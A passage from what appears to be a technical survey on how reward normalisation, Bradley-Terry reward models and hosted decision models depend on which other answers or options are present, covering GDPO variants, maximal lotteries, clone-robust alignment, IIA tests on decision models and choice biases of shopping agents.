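These figures show that whether an answer is labelled good or bad on a given reward often depends on the other answers in its group. They do not measure how often answers reverse order. The label depends on the group's means, whereas an order reversal depends on its standard deviations, so either can change without the other. Training software already records every reward, so with little extra computation a developer could delete each answer in turn, recompute the advantages and count the pairs that change order.

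*GD²PO* (2026), a successor to GDPO, filters out answers labelled as conflicted, meaning that their normalised rewards pull in opposite directions. Whether the model learns from an answer at all therefore depends on the rest of the group. Xu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the discarded answers matched the correct tool calls exactly. Their method recovers some of the loss by finding pairs in which one answer dominates the other and training the model to prefer the dominant one. Whether one answer dominates another does not depend on any third answer. In single runs on a test of tool use, this raised accuracy from GD²PO's 62.5 per cent to 65.0 per cent for one model, and from 64.7 to 66.0 per cent for another. The method does not help with a pair like A and B, where neither answer dominates and the preference depends on the exchange rate between the rewards.

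### Changing the weights during training

Jiang and colleagues, whose experiments went badly for GDPO, propose to multiply each stated weight by the reward's standard deviation. They present this as a way to favour rewards with a strong signal. In the formula it does something simpler. The standard deviation in the new weight cancels the one in the divisor, and what remains is

advantage = (weighted total − mean weighted total) / (sum of w_k · σ_k).

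This method also sums the rewards first, but divides by a different common divisor. It therefore orders any two answers as their raw totals do, whatever else is in the group. The divisor is never smaller than GRPO's, so the advantages are never larger in magnitude, and they shrink most where the rewards conflict. Accuracy in mathematics was 42.2 and 47.5 per cent, compared with 39.0 and 46.3 per cent for ordinary summing, and the gains on tool use were about 5 points. Since both methods order the answers in a group identically, any real improvement must come from the size of the updates.

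Olaleye and colleagues correct for correlation between rewards. If format and length rise and fall together with correctness, a sum of normalised rewards counts their shared variation three times. Their method first removes the correlations by whitening the rewards, then applies the stated weights. It also computes means and standard deviations over the whole batch, so all prompts in the batch share one exchange rate, but an answer to a different question can now affect the order of A and B.

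The correction can give a reward a negative weight, which trains the model to lower that reward. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, this happens to the second reward when the correlation between them exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1.0 and 0.3. In a mathematics experiment with those weights, the correlation between the correctness and format rewards started at about 0.98, which makes the whitened weights 2.94 and −2.01. The model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format, and its format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool use with three rewards, the method reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven runs, by 3.8 per cent on average, but accuracy on new prompts was no better. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend it for improving accuracy.

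A related proposal, *CorrGRPO* (2026), uses the correlations only to rescale. When applied to GDPO, it multiplies all the final advantages in a batch by the same number, so it preserves GDPO's order of the answers, including any rank reversals.

Jiang and colleagues' method keeps the exchange rate between rewards fixed, but the rate depends on the stated weights and the raw units of the rewards. Dividing each reward by a standard deviation set before training and held constant would also fix the rate, and the result would not depend on the units.

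### Why stated weights steer behaviour poorly

Even with a fixed exchange rate, weights give only coarse control over the compromise. With weight w on correctness and 1 − w on brevity, A's lead over B in raw rewards is 30w − 20(1 − w). This is zero at w = 0.4, a critical weight like the one for two neighbouring countries in the Human Development Index. A model that maximises the weighted sum always writes B below this weight and always writes A above it, so changing the weight has no effect unless it crosses 0.4.

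A balanced answer can lose at every weight, even when the developer wants exactly that balance. Suppose the model could also write M, which scores (74, 69), almost halfway between A and B on both rewards. At w = 0.4, A and B both total 72 and M totals 71. B beats M at any lower weight, and A beats M at any higher weight.

Real training is smoother than this. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy then multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^(η × A's lead), where a small η means a strong penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and η is 1, moving the weight from 0.39 to 0.41 raises the probability of A from 38 to 62 per cent. If η is 10, the same change raises it from 0.7 to 99.3 per cent. Xu and colleagues and Olaleye and colleagues trained without this penalty. Different prompts also have different critical weights, so the average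 over all prompts can change gradually while the behaviour on each one jumps.

Liu and colleagues tested how well weights steer a model in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Because the experiment covered four weights and one model, it cannot show whether the share jumped abruptly or rose steeply but continuously.

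They attribute the weak response to lowering the length weight to the difference in difficulty between the rewards. Writing a short answer is much easier than solving a hard problem, and in their training runs with equal weights, the models reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Under GDPO, the growing weight of a mastered reward may also contribute. In the group of 16 with one overlong answer, length outweighs correctness at any length weight above 0.48, so halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 would not change which reward prevails. But GRPO has no such effect, and its AIME results changed even less, by at most 0.4 percentage points between those two weights, so difficulty must explain much of the weak response.

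Changing the reward did work. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing and the priority of correctness over length no longer depended on a weight. Lowering the length reward's weight then steadily increased the share of overlong answers. With equal weights, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent under GDPO, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

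Jiang and colleagues varied the weights more widely, from 0.1 to 0.9 for accuracy. Under GDPO, the balance between accuracy and the second objective fluctuated without a clear pattern. When the rewards were summed first, changing the weights soon stopped having an effect. Their own method orders answers exactly as summing does but gave a better range of compromises, so a fixed order is evidently not enough to make weights a reliable control.

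Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call reward weights "an unreliable interface" and do not add rewards together before the update. Their method trains one policy for each reward, plus a single negative policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. The policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. To choose each token, the system takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' scores for each candidate and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's score. Users can change these weights after training with immediate effect, whereas changing reward weights requires retraining.

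With one model, their method had a combined accuracy and format score of 62.7 on two sets of science questions, compared with 45.0 for GDPO and 41.4 for summing the rewards first. Most of that gain came from following the format. With another model, the method led its best rival by only 0.6 points. With a third, the reported lead was 8.0 points, but one of the averages used to calculate it does not match its components, and recomputing that average reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

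In this design, each policy still learns from advantages divided by the group's standard deviation, so a reward that hardly varies can have a large effect on its own policy. How much one reward counts against another then depends partly on how strongly each policy has learned, and partly on weights that the user can adjust after seeing how the model behaves.

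## Reward models learned from people who disagree

In most of the experiments above, a simple program computed each reward. No such program can judge whether an answer is kind or clearly written, so developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If the annotators want different things, fitting the reward model determines how much each group's wishes count, although nobody has stated any weights.

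### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual method, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that answer i has a score r_i, and that an annotator prefers i to j with probability

e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)).

The predicted chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 73 per cent when the first answer scores 1 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as likely as possible. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer B to R, and there are no other answers, B's best-fit score is higher than R's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

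With more answers, the best fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. If the prediction were too low for some answer, raising that answer's score would fit the data better. Against a fixed set of opponents, a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their average win rates, as the Borda count does. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) reprints a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which assumes plenty of data, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

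*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, defines the average over whatever distribution of answers the developer used for the comparisons. The lead of answer a over answer b in average win rate is therefore

sum over all opponents y of (share of y in the data) × (a's win rate against y − b's win rate against y).

If everybody's choices followed the same Bradley-Terry model, the better of two answers would have the higher win rate against every opponent, and no change in the opponents' shares of the comparisons could reverse the order. A reversal requires an opponent against which the less popular of the two answers does better, and disagreement among annotators can easily produce one.

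### Two colours, then three

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use five people who choose a favourite colour from red (R), blue (B) and, in one version, green (G).

| | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Without G | R, then B | B, then R |
| With G | R, then G, then B | B, then R, then G |

B is the majority's favourite in both versions, and no voter changes how they rank R and B. Without G, B beats R by 3 votes to 2. With G, R has the highest total at 7, from 2 votes against B and 5 against G. B has 6, from 3 votes against each of the others, and G has 2.

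The fitted scores show what goes wrong.

| Comparison | People who choose the first | Bradley-Terry prediction with G in the data |
|---|---|---|
| R against B | 40% | 58% |
| B against G | 60% | 78% |
| R against G | 100% | 82% |

No scores for B, R and G can match the middle column. The first two rows put B above R and G by the same amount, so R and G should tie, but everyone prefers R to G. The closest fit puts R 0.31 ahead of B, whereas B leads R by 0.41 when G is absent.

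Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each version they generated 2,048 comparisons, drawing a pair of colours and a person at random each time. They fitted a reward model and then trained the language model with Proximal Policy Optimization. The trained model almost never answered R when the data contained two colours, but almost always did when it contained three.

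The switch was nearly total because they left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty were moderate (η = 1 in the previous section's formula) and the original model wrote R and B equally often, R's share of those two answers would rise from 40 to 58 per cent.

The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. In the experiment, a third of the comparisons were between R and B. If half were, and the rest were split evenly between the other two pairs, R and B would tie, and if more than half were, B would be ahead.

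R can be defended as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five people rank B last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this preference for broadly acceptable answers could help explain why some models feel like "the safe average". But the case for R depends entirely on where people place G, and it is a good case only if ranking G between R and B shows that someone feels strongly about the difference between R and B.

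### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries, a voting method from the 1960s, as a replacement. A lottery assigns each answer a probability that the model will give it. The margin of one answer over another is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery has a positive average margin over it. It is also the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each name an answer and each player's payoff is the margin of their answer over the other's.

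The lottery gives probability 1 to a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer by majority. B beats R and G by three to two each, so the lottery chooses B with or without G, and R's five-to-zero win over G doesn't affect the result.

Self-Play Preference Optimization trains a model towards this lottery. The model writes several answers, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others, so the reward depends on what the model currently writes. If the model mostly writes R, B earns a higher reward by beating R. Once the model rarely writes G, R gains little from beating G. In the experiment, the model settled on B with probability close to 1 in both versions.

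Another experiment used three people whose majority preferences form a cycle. The lottery-trained model gave each colour about a third of the time. Ordinary RLHF converged on a single colour, G in that run, although the preferences favour none of them.

The experiment made the lottery method's task easier by supplying the exact share of people who preferred one colour to another. With real answers, the method would need a learned model of those preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite two studies of text summarisation in which related methods did better than RLHF, with a language model as judge, but these studies compared overall quality and did not test the effect of adding an answer.

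Maximal lotteries also depend more on which other answers are available than the colour test suggests. Suppose one person ranks the colours B, R, G, two rank them R, G, B, and two rank them G, B, R. B beats R by three to two, so without G the lottery always chooses B. G beats B by four to one and loses to R by three to two. When G is included, the lottery gives R a 60 per cent chance and B and G 20 per cent each. Adding G makes R three times as likely as B, even though nobody has changed how they rank those two.

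This is consistent with the theorem that maximal lotteries satisfy a form of IIA, because the theorem concerns the group's preference between lotteries, not the ratio of the probabilities in the final lottery. That preference can be cyclic, and it still favours B over R when only those two are compared. Maximal lotteries do guarantee that removing an answer with zero probability leaves the lottery maximal, and that copying an answer only divides that answer's own probability.

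### Choosing from longer lists

An earlier criticism of RLHF used the name IIA for a different property, the psychologist Duncan Luce's assumption about how people choose. Under this assumption, the ratio between how often people choose two options stays the same whatever else is on the list. The Bradley-Terry model and its extension to longer lists both include this assumption.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *RLHF and IIA* that Luce's assumption can make a reward model favour the wrong answers. Suppose half of people choose "dog" and half choose "cat". Adding "feline", a synonym for "cat", should split the cat lovers evenly between the two words and leave "dog" with half the choices. Under Luce's assumption, however, "dog" and "cat" must remain equally popular, so each of the three words gets a third.

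If 60 per cent of people want a concise answer and 40 per cent want a long one, offering two concise answers and one long one can split the majority's choices evenly. Each concise answer then gets 30 per cent of the choices and the long one gets 40. A reward model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) gives the long answer the highest score, although most people want a concise one.

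Xu and colleagues' main results concern populations like this one, with two types of people and two types of answer, choosing among three answers at a time.

With ordinary pairwise data, the formula for average win rates shows no rank reversal in this example. A concise answer beats a long one 60 per cent of the time, and two answers of the same kind tie. The concise answer's win rate is therefore 10 points higher than the long answer's against either kind of opponent, so changing the mix of the two kinds cannot reverse their ranking. In a population like this, the criticism applies to longer lists but not to pairs.

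Xu and colleagues say that RLHF assumes IIA, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that RLHF violates it. Both are right. RLHF fits a model in which each choice satisfies Luce's version of IIA. When people disagree, their pooled choices do not satisfy it, and the resulting ranking violates Arrow's version.

### Near-copies in the comparison data

With three kinds of answer, copies can reverse a ranking even when annotators only compare pairs. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three groups of people, making up 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the population. These are the win rates, where an answer's rate against itself counts as 0.50:

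| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Adding a copy of c gives a and b a second, identical opponent. Since b does well against c and a does not, b moves into first place. In Belton and Gear's example the copied option lost its lead, but here c is last both before and after, and adding the copy reverses the order of a and b. If a and b are equally common in the data, a stays ahead until answers like c make up about 42 per cent of the data.

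The three majorities form a cycle, so no answer beats both of the others. This makes it less obvious which answer should win than in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' example, which has no cycle and is therefore the stronger objection to fitted rewards. Still, it is hard to see why a duplicate should decide the winner.

The proposed remedy weights each answer by how unusual it is. A computer first converts every answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with answers at three corners of a square, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer close to the third corner reduces the third answer's weight to 0.025 and gives the new answer 0.395, while the other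 two weights change only slightly. The fitting procedure then weights each comparison by the product of its two answers' weights. An exact copy of c shares c's weight, so a returns to first place.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding an answer changes each existing score by no more than a chosen tolerance, however small, if the new answer is close enough to one already in the data. The proof assumes that similar answers have similar value to each annotator and that the recorded win rates match the true ones. The weighted and ordinary methods give the same scores when answers are evenly spread.

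The guarantee does not cover an answer unlike the rest, such as G in the colour example. The method also replaces one kind of dependence with another, because an isolated answer gets a large weight even if it is merely odd. Its weight depends on the embedding and on where the developer draws the boundary of the space of possible answers.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a trial in which GPT-4o mini both described Paris and simulated the annotators. The descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and three groups of annotators ranked these topics in the same cyclical pattern as in the table. Each data set had 1,000 comparisons, and one included "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of food-related descriptions from a third to a half. The ordinary reward model then gave the highest average score to art instead of romance, while the weighted version barely changed.

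### When everybody agrees and the reward model does not

So far we have assumed that each answer could have any score. A real reward model must also score answers that no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the answers, and this restricts the rankings it can produce.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of features. They propose two requirements:

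- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences between pairs form a ranking, and the reward model can express that ranking, it should produce it.

When scores are unrestricted, the Bradley-Terry fit meets the first requirement but can fail the second, as with the colours. Ge and colleagues prove that when scores must be weighted sums of features, Bradley-Terry and many other fitting methods can fail both. Their proof uses six answers, three of which are near-copies of the other three, and two groups that disagree about every pair except one. Both groups prefer c′ to its near-copy c, but the fitted reward ranks c higher because the comparisons among the other answers determine the feature weights.

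Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that involves only one person but limits the size of the feature weights. Suppose answers a, b and c have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the person's weights are 0.1 and 1. The person scores a at 0.1, c at 0.009 and b at 0, so they prefer c to b. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the best fit is about (1, 0.004), which puts b above c. The comparisons of a with b and c depend almost entirely on the first feature, so nearly all the weight goes there. The comparison between b and c has little influence because the two are so similar. When several people disagree, the failure can occur without an explicit limit, because large differences in score fit some people's choices badly.

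They apply this to systems whose "voters" are written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer could then get a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, given suitable limits on the networks' parameters. But they choose the reward model first and then construct answers for which unanimity fails. Their counterexample for a quadratic reward needs eight carefully placed answers, and those for more flexible models need more. The theorems show that failure is possible, but not how often a large reward model fails on ordinary data.

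Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both requirements. It favours answers that beat many others by majority, as far as the weighted sum allows, and never overrides a unanimous preference. The number of answers that a given answer beats still depends on which others are present, so the rule still depends on the option set.

### Whether broader data would be enough

One objection is that these collections are all small and contrived, and that any one answer would have less influence in broad, well-sampled data. A single added answer does have little influence in a large collection. Adding one to 1,000 equally common answers changes the gap between two average win rates by at most 0.002, which could reverse only a near-tie.

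Hollender and Kraiczy also found support for the reply. Under some further assumptions, rewards that are weighted sums of features respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space uniformly and the compared answers are always equally far apart. Majority consistency can still fail. They suggest that developers design or reweight their data with these conditions in mind.

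But a large collection does not help when a whole kind of answer becomes more common, as food did in the Paris trial. In the colour experiment every pair was equally likely to be compared, and more comparisons would only have made R's win more certain. Someone also has to decide what "evenly sampled" means. Language models usually write the answers that annotators compare, so the mix reflects what those models tend to write and can change whenever developers replace the models.

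*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that which pairs are compared matters even with a virtually unlimited annotation budget. Selecting pairs using Borda and majority-win counts gave more stable rewards than selecting pairs at random. This supports careful sampling, but it does not show what happens when new answers are added.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more reassuring result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Developers often collect one label per pair, but each label records only one person's view, so the majority in the data may differ from the majority in the population. If a separately chosen random person labels each pair of colours, R beats both other colours 40 per cent of the time and B does so 36 per cent of the time. In the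 remaining 24 per cent, the labels form a cycle.

The same paper reports that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That cannot be true for any fixed number of answers, since with three answers and random rankings the chance levels off at about 9 per cent. Cycles become more likely with more answers, but they don't always affect the top choice. One answer can beat all the others even when there is a cycle among them, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out.

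Collecting more comparisons also cannot show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations that both choose b over a two thirds of the time. In the first, everyone values b above a by 0.69 on the Bradley-Terry scale. In a version of the second, half the people prefer b by 4.6 and the other half prefer a by 0.65, so b's average lead is 1.98, almost three times its lead in the first. Unlimited comparisons of a and b would look the same in both populations.

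No one yet knows how often copies or unbalanced collections change the learned ranking in practice. Procaccia and colleagues caution against using their Paris trial to estimate this, because answers to a plain request to describe the city would probably divide less sharply into topics.

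## A decision model tested with added options

By contrast, researchers have directly measured how added options affect decision models. A decision model reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Developers use such models to sort customer messages or to choose which tool an AI agent should call next. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that customers use over the internet. They registered their hypotheses and fixed the test items and analysis code before the first measurement.

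Jev's task has one question, with one correct label for each text, and no competing objectives to weight or normalise. The results therefore concern how an AI system responds to a longer list of options, not how it trades one objective against another.

### Measuring a shift in the odds

Jev labelled 2,500 texts from three public data sets: 1,000 messages to a bank, with 77 possible labels; 1,000 requests to a digital assistant, with 150; and 500 news articles, with four. For each text, Rajput and colleagues took the right label and its main rival, the wrong label with the highest probability in a preliminary run. Jev first chose between these two. They then added a third label of one of five kinds:

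- a label from another subject area;
- a random label from the same data set;
- a label similar to the right one;
- a label similar to the rival;
- a paraphrase of the rival.

With further tests of longer lists and a possible remedy, the study took 299,463 calls to Jev.

The measure is the log-odds, ln(probability of the right label / probability of the rival), in nats. If Jev satisfied IIA, adding a third label would not change the log-odds. A shift of 0.20 nats multiplies the odds by e^0.20, or 1.22, which turns an even chance into 55 to 45. A shift of 0.52 nats multiplies them by 1.68 (63 to 37), and a shift of 1 nat multiplies them by 2.72 (73 to 27).

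Jev gives slightly different probabilities when it receives the same call twice, so part of any measured shift is noise. To remove the noise, Rajput and colleagues ran every option set twice and corrected the squared shifts. Suppose the true shift is 0.30 nats and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.16. The squared measured shift then averages 0.30² + 0.16² = 0.116. The differences between repeated calls give an estimate of 0.16², and subtracting it leaves 0.09, the square of the true shift. The researchers averaged these corrected squares over the texts and took the square root to get the root-mean-square shift. They also averaged over both orders of the right label and its rival to cancel any advantage from being listed first.

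### How far the odds moved

The table gives two figures for the size of the shift, the first for the bank messages and the second for the assistant requests. A positive average shift favours the right label. The last column gives the share of bank messages for which Jev's top choice changed.

| Added label | Size of shift, nats | Average shift, nats | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From another subject | 0.20, 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
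| Random, same data set | 0.20, 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the right label | 0.31, 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.32, 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.52, 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

For comparison, the noise was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and repeating an identical call changed the top choice for 1.0 per cent of the messages. Adding labels from another subject moved the odds by 0.20 nats or more, even though those labels received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability. If Jev gave each label a fixed score and then rescaled the scores to add up to 1, adding labels would not change the ratio between two existing labels' scores. Rajput and colleagues infer that each label's score depends on the rest of the list, though they did not look inside the model.

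In the first three rows the shifts are much larger than their averages, so the added label helped the right answer on some texts and hurt it on others. This is why accuracy hardly changed, from 85.5 per cent with two labels to between 85.3 and 86.1 per cent with three. As with neighbouring countries in the Human Development Index, the top choice changes mainly where two options are close. The shifts in the table come from "contested" texts, about a quarter of the total, on which the right label and its rival each had a probability of at least 5 per cent. On these texts, the top choice changed in 14 to 16 per cent of cases, and in 31 per cent when the added label was a paraphrase. Some of the changes after a paraphrase may only repeat the same mistake in other words, by replacing the rival with its own paraphrase.

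Longer lists moved the odds further. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list with labels from other subjects, the shift was 0.26 nats with four labels, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1.02 nats could move a probability of 70 per cent to as low as 46 or as high as 86 per cent. Accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent. When the padding started with labels from the same data set, the shift at 255 labels was smaller, at 0.80 nats, and accuracy was 83.9 per cent. A company that acts automatically whenever Jev gives a probability of at least 70 per cent would therefore need to reset that threshold each time it changed the list. But it could safely ask several questions in one call, because including as many as 128 unrelated yes/no questions changed the average probability by less than 0.001.

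The direction of the shift differs between models. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) repeated the test on Laya, a small open decision model, with up to 35 options. Each doubling of the list raised the log-odds of the right answer over a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07 nats, whereas Jev's log-odds fell on long lists of unrelated labels. Laya's accuracy still fell as the list grew, because the right answer had more rivals to beat. The researchers used synthetic texts labelled by a language model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real texts.

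General-purpose language models show the same dependence. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is. With all the answers listed, a model might give 84 per cent to "very important" and 7 per cent to "not very important". Removing "not at all important", which had received almost no probability, might change these figures to 75 and 15 per cent. The odds of "very important" against "not very important" would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a shift of 0.88 nats in log-odds.

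### What a paraphrase reveals about the choice rule

Rajput and colleagues used the paraphrase to distinguish between two well-known rules from psychology for how a copied option should affect a choice. Under Luce's choice rule, which the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same when another option is added. A copy of the rival therefore takes probability from the right answer, as "feline" did from "dog".

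Amos Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, describes a chooser who picks one feature, discards every option that lacks it, and continues with other features until one option remains. The chooser is more likely to pick important features first. A copy has the same features as its original, so the two survive or drop out together. Adding a copy of a wrong answer therefore leaves the right answer's probability unchanged, and the wrong answer and its copy split the probability that the wrong answer had before.

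The table gives average probabilities on 547 contested texts.

| | Right label | Rival | Paraphrase of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| Luce's rule predicts | about 49% | about 25.5% | about 25.5% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The right label lost very little probability, much as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability it shared with the rival, instead of the predicted half. The log odds of the right label against the original rival therefore rose by 0.365 nats, roughly midway between Luce's prediction of zero and the 0.69 (ln 2) that elimination by aspects predicts.

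Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev treats a paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original. But the paraphrases, which a language model drafted, may cause part of the gap. A paraphrase that fits the text less well than the original wording should get less than half, however Jev chooses. A test with exact copies would help separate the two explanations.

Other decision models handle paraphrases much worse. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) added five paraphrases of a wrong answer to the options for each question, which cut Laya's accuracy from 88 to 56 per cent. When a customer asked about the interest rate on a credit card, Laya initially gave the right answer a probability of 91 per cent. Adding five paraphrases of "ATM locator" reduced this to 17 per cent, and Laya chose the ATM locator.

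The accuracy of a model that scores each option separately also fell, from 96 to 57 per cent. Ahmmed and Tuhin attribute this to copies diluting the right answer's probability under Luce's rule, but dilution alone cannot change the top choice. If the right answer has a probability of 60 per cent and a wrong one has 40, adding five exact copies of the wrong answer reduces the right one to 20 per cent, but each of the six wrong ones has only 13.3. The fall must come from paraphrases that happened to score higher than the right answer. Each added paraphrase makes this more likely.

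Their remedy reduces an option's score by the logarithm of its number of near-copies, which are identified by the similarity of the model's internal representations. When the copies are exact and each option is scored separately, this restores the original probabilities. With five paraphrases, it raised the separate scorer's accuracy from 57 to 74 per cent. It did not work on Laya, where the options influence one another before they are scored. Laya reached 74 per cent only after additional training that stopped this influence.

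### One yes/no question per option

Rajput and colleagues tested a more direct remedy on Jev. They asked a separate yes/no question about each label, instead of asking which label fits best, and chose the one with the highest probability of "yes". This almost completely removed the dependence on the option set. Neither adding a label nor padding the set to as many as 128 labels moved the ratio between two options' scores by more than 0.02 nats.

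But accuracy with the yes/no questions was 8.7 percentage points lower than with the ordinary list, and at 128 labels it was 69.3 per cent against 84.9. Ties explain little of this, since they occurred in only 3.9 per cent of calls. A plausible reason is that many labels in these data sets differ only in detail, and a model that sees them together can use those details to choose. The information that makes one option's score depend on the others may also make the choice more accurate. Rajput and colleagues recommend the list for picking an answer and the yes/no questions for scores that must be comparable across lists.

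Results from two comparison models support the same conclusion. One, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and then rescales the scores. The other prompts the language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base with the whole list and reads off the probability of each label. The accuracy figures cover only contested texts.

| | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of shift from one added label, nats | 0.20–0.52 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.70–1.10 |
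| Accuracy with 2 labels | 72.9% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255 labels, same data set first | 67.8% | 59.2% | 51.0% |

Kev-4B comes close to satisfying IIA. It is slightly more accurate than Jev with two labels but much less accurate with 255. Adding labels hardly changes its scores for the right label and the rival, but with 255 labels, one of the others often scores higher than the right one. Dependence on the list does not guarantee accuracy either, since the language model had the largest shifts and the most errors.

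*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) proposes a compromise called Runoff, which scores every option alone and then compares a shortlist of the highest-scoring ones with one another. Runoff was designed to stop the order of the list from affecting the answer, and it did so for every model that gives the same output to the same call. An option can influence the final comparison only if it makes the shortlist. Khan and his co-authors found that using a shortlist did not reliably improve Laya's accuracy on new kinds of question.

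### Agents that choose among products

An AI agent that shops for someone also has to weigh competing objectives, because products differ in price, quality and other attributes. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent viewed the pages of two similar products and put the better one in the cart.

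For 14 of the 17 models, having the higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by 34 to 81 percentage points. Among 30 people who made the same choices, the difference was 5 points and not statistically significant. A lower price had a smaller effect for most models, but when both products had equal ratings, that effect rose from 25 to 76 points for GPT-5 and from 30 to 93 for Llama 4 Maverick. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the agents roughly follow a rule of comparing ratings first and prices second. The size of a difference had little influence, so an agent might respond to a slightly lower price almost as strongly as to a much lower one.

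An agent that strictly followed the ratings-then-price rule would satisfy IIA, because the rule compares two products without reference to a third. The experiment could not test this because it offered only pairs. A smaller trial with six models and 20 sets of three products confirmed that ratings dominated, but it did not compare the same two products with and without the third. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) found that most sales phrases, apart from strong claims of popularity, had little effect on Jev's product choices, but that study also used pairs.

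*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) varied the number of options. Agents had to find a restaurant with the right dishes and amenities at a low price. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value customers received, net of price, fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. This is not a clean test of IIA, because most agents contacted only a few businesses and tended to accept early offers, so a longer list could change which businesses they considered.

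### Dominated decoys

The cleanest test adds a decoy, an option that only one of the two main options dominates. People then tend to choose the dominating option more often, which psychologists call the attraction effect. The effect is well documented in laboratories, but researchers have seldom looked for it among real shoppers. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 3.6 million wine purchases from British grocery stores, and report in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* that decoys bias real choices too.

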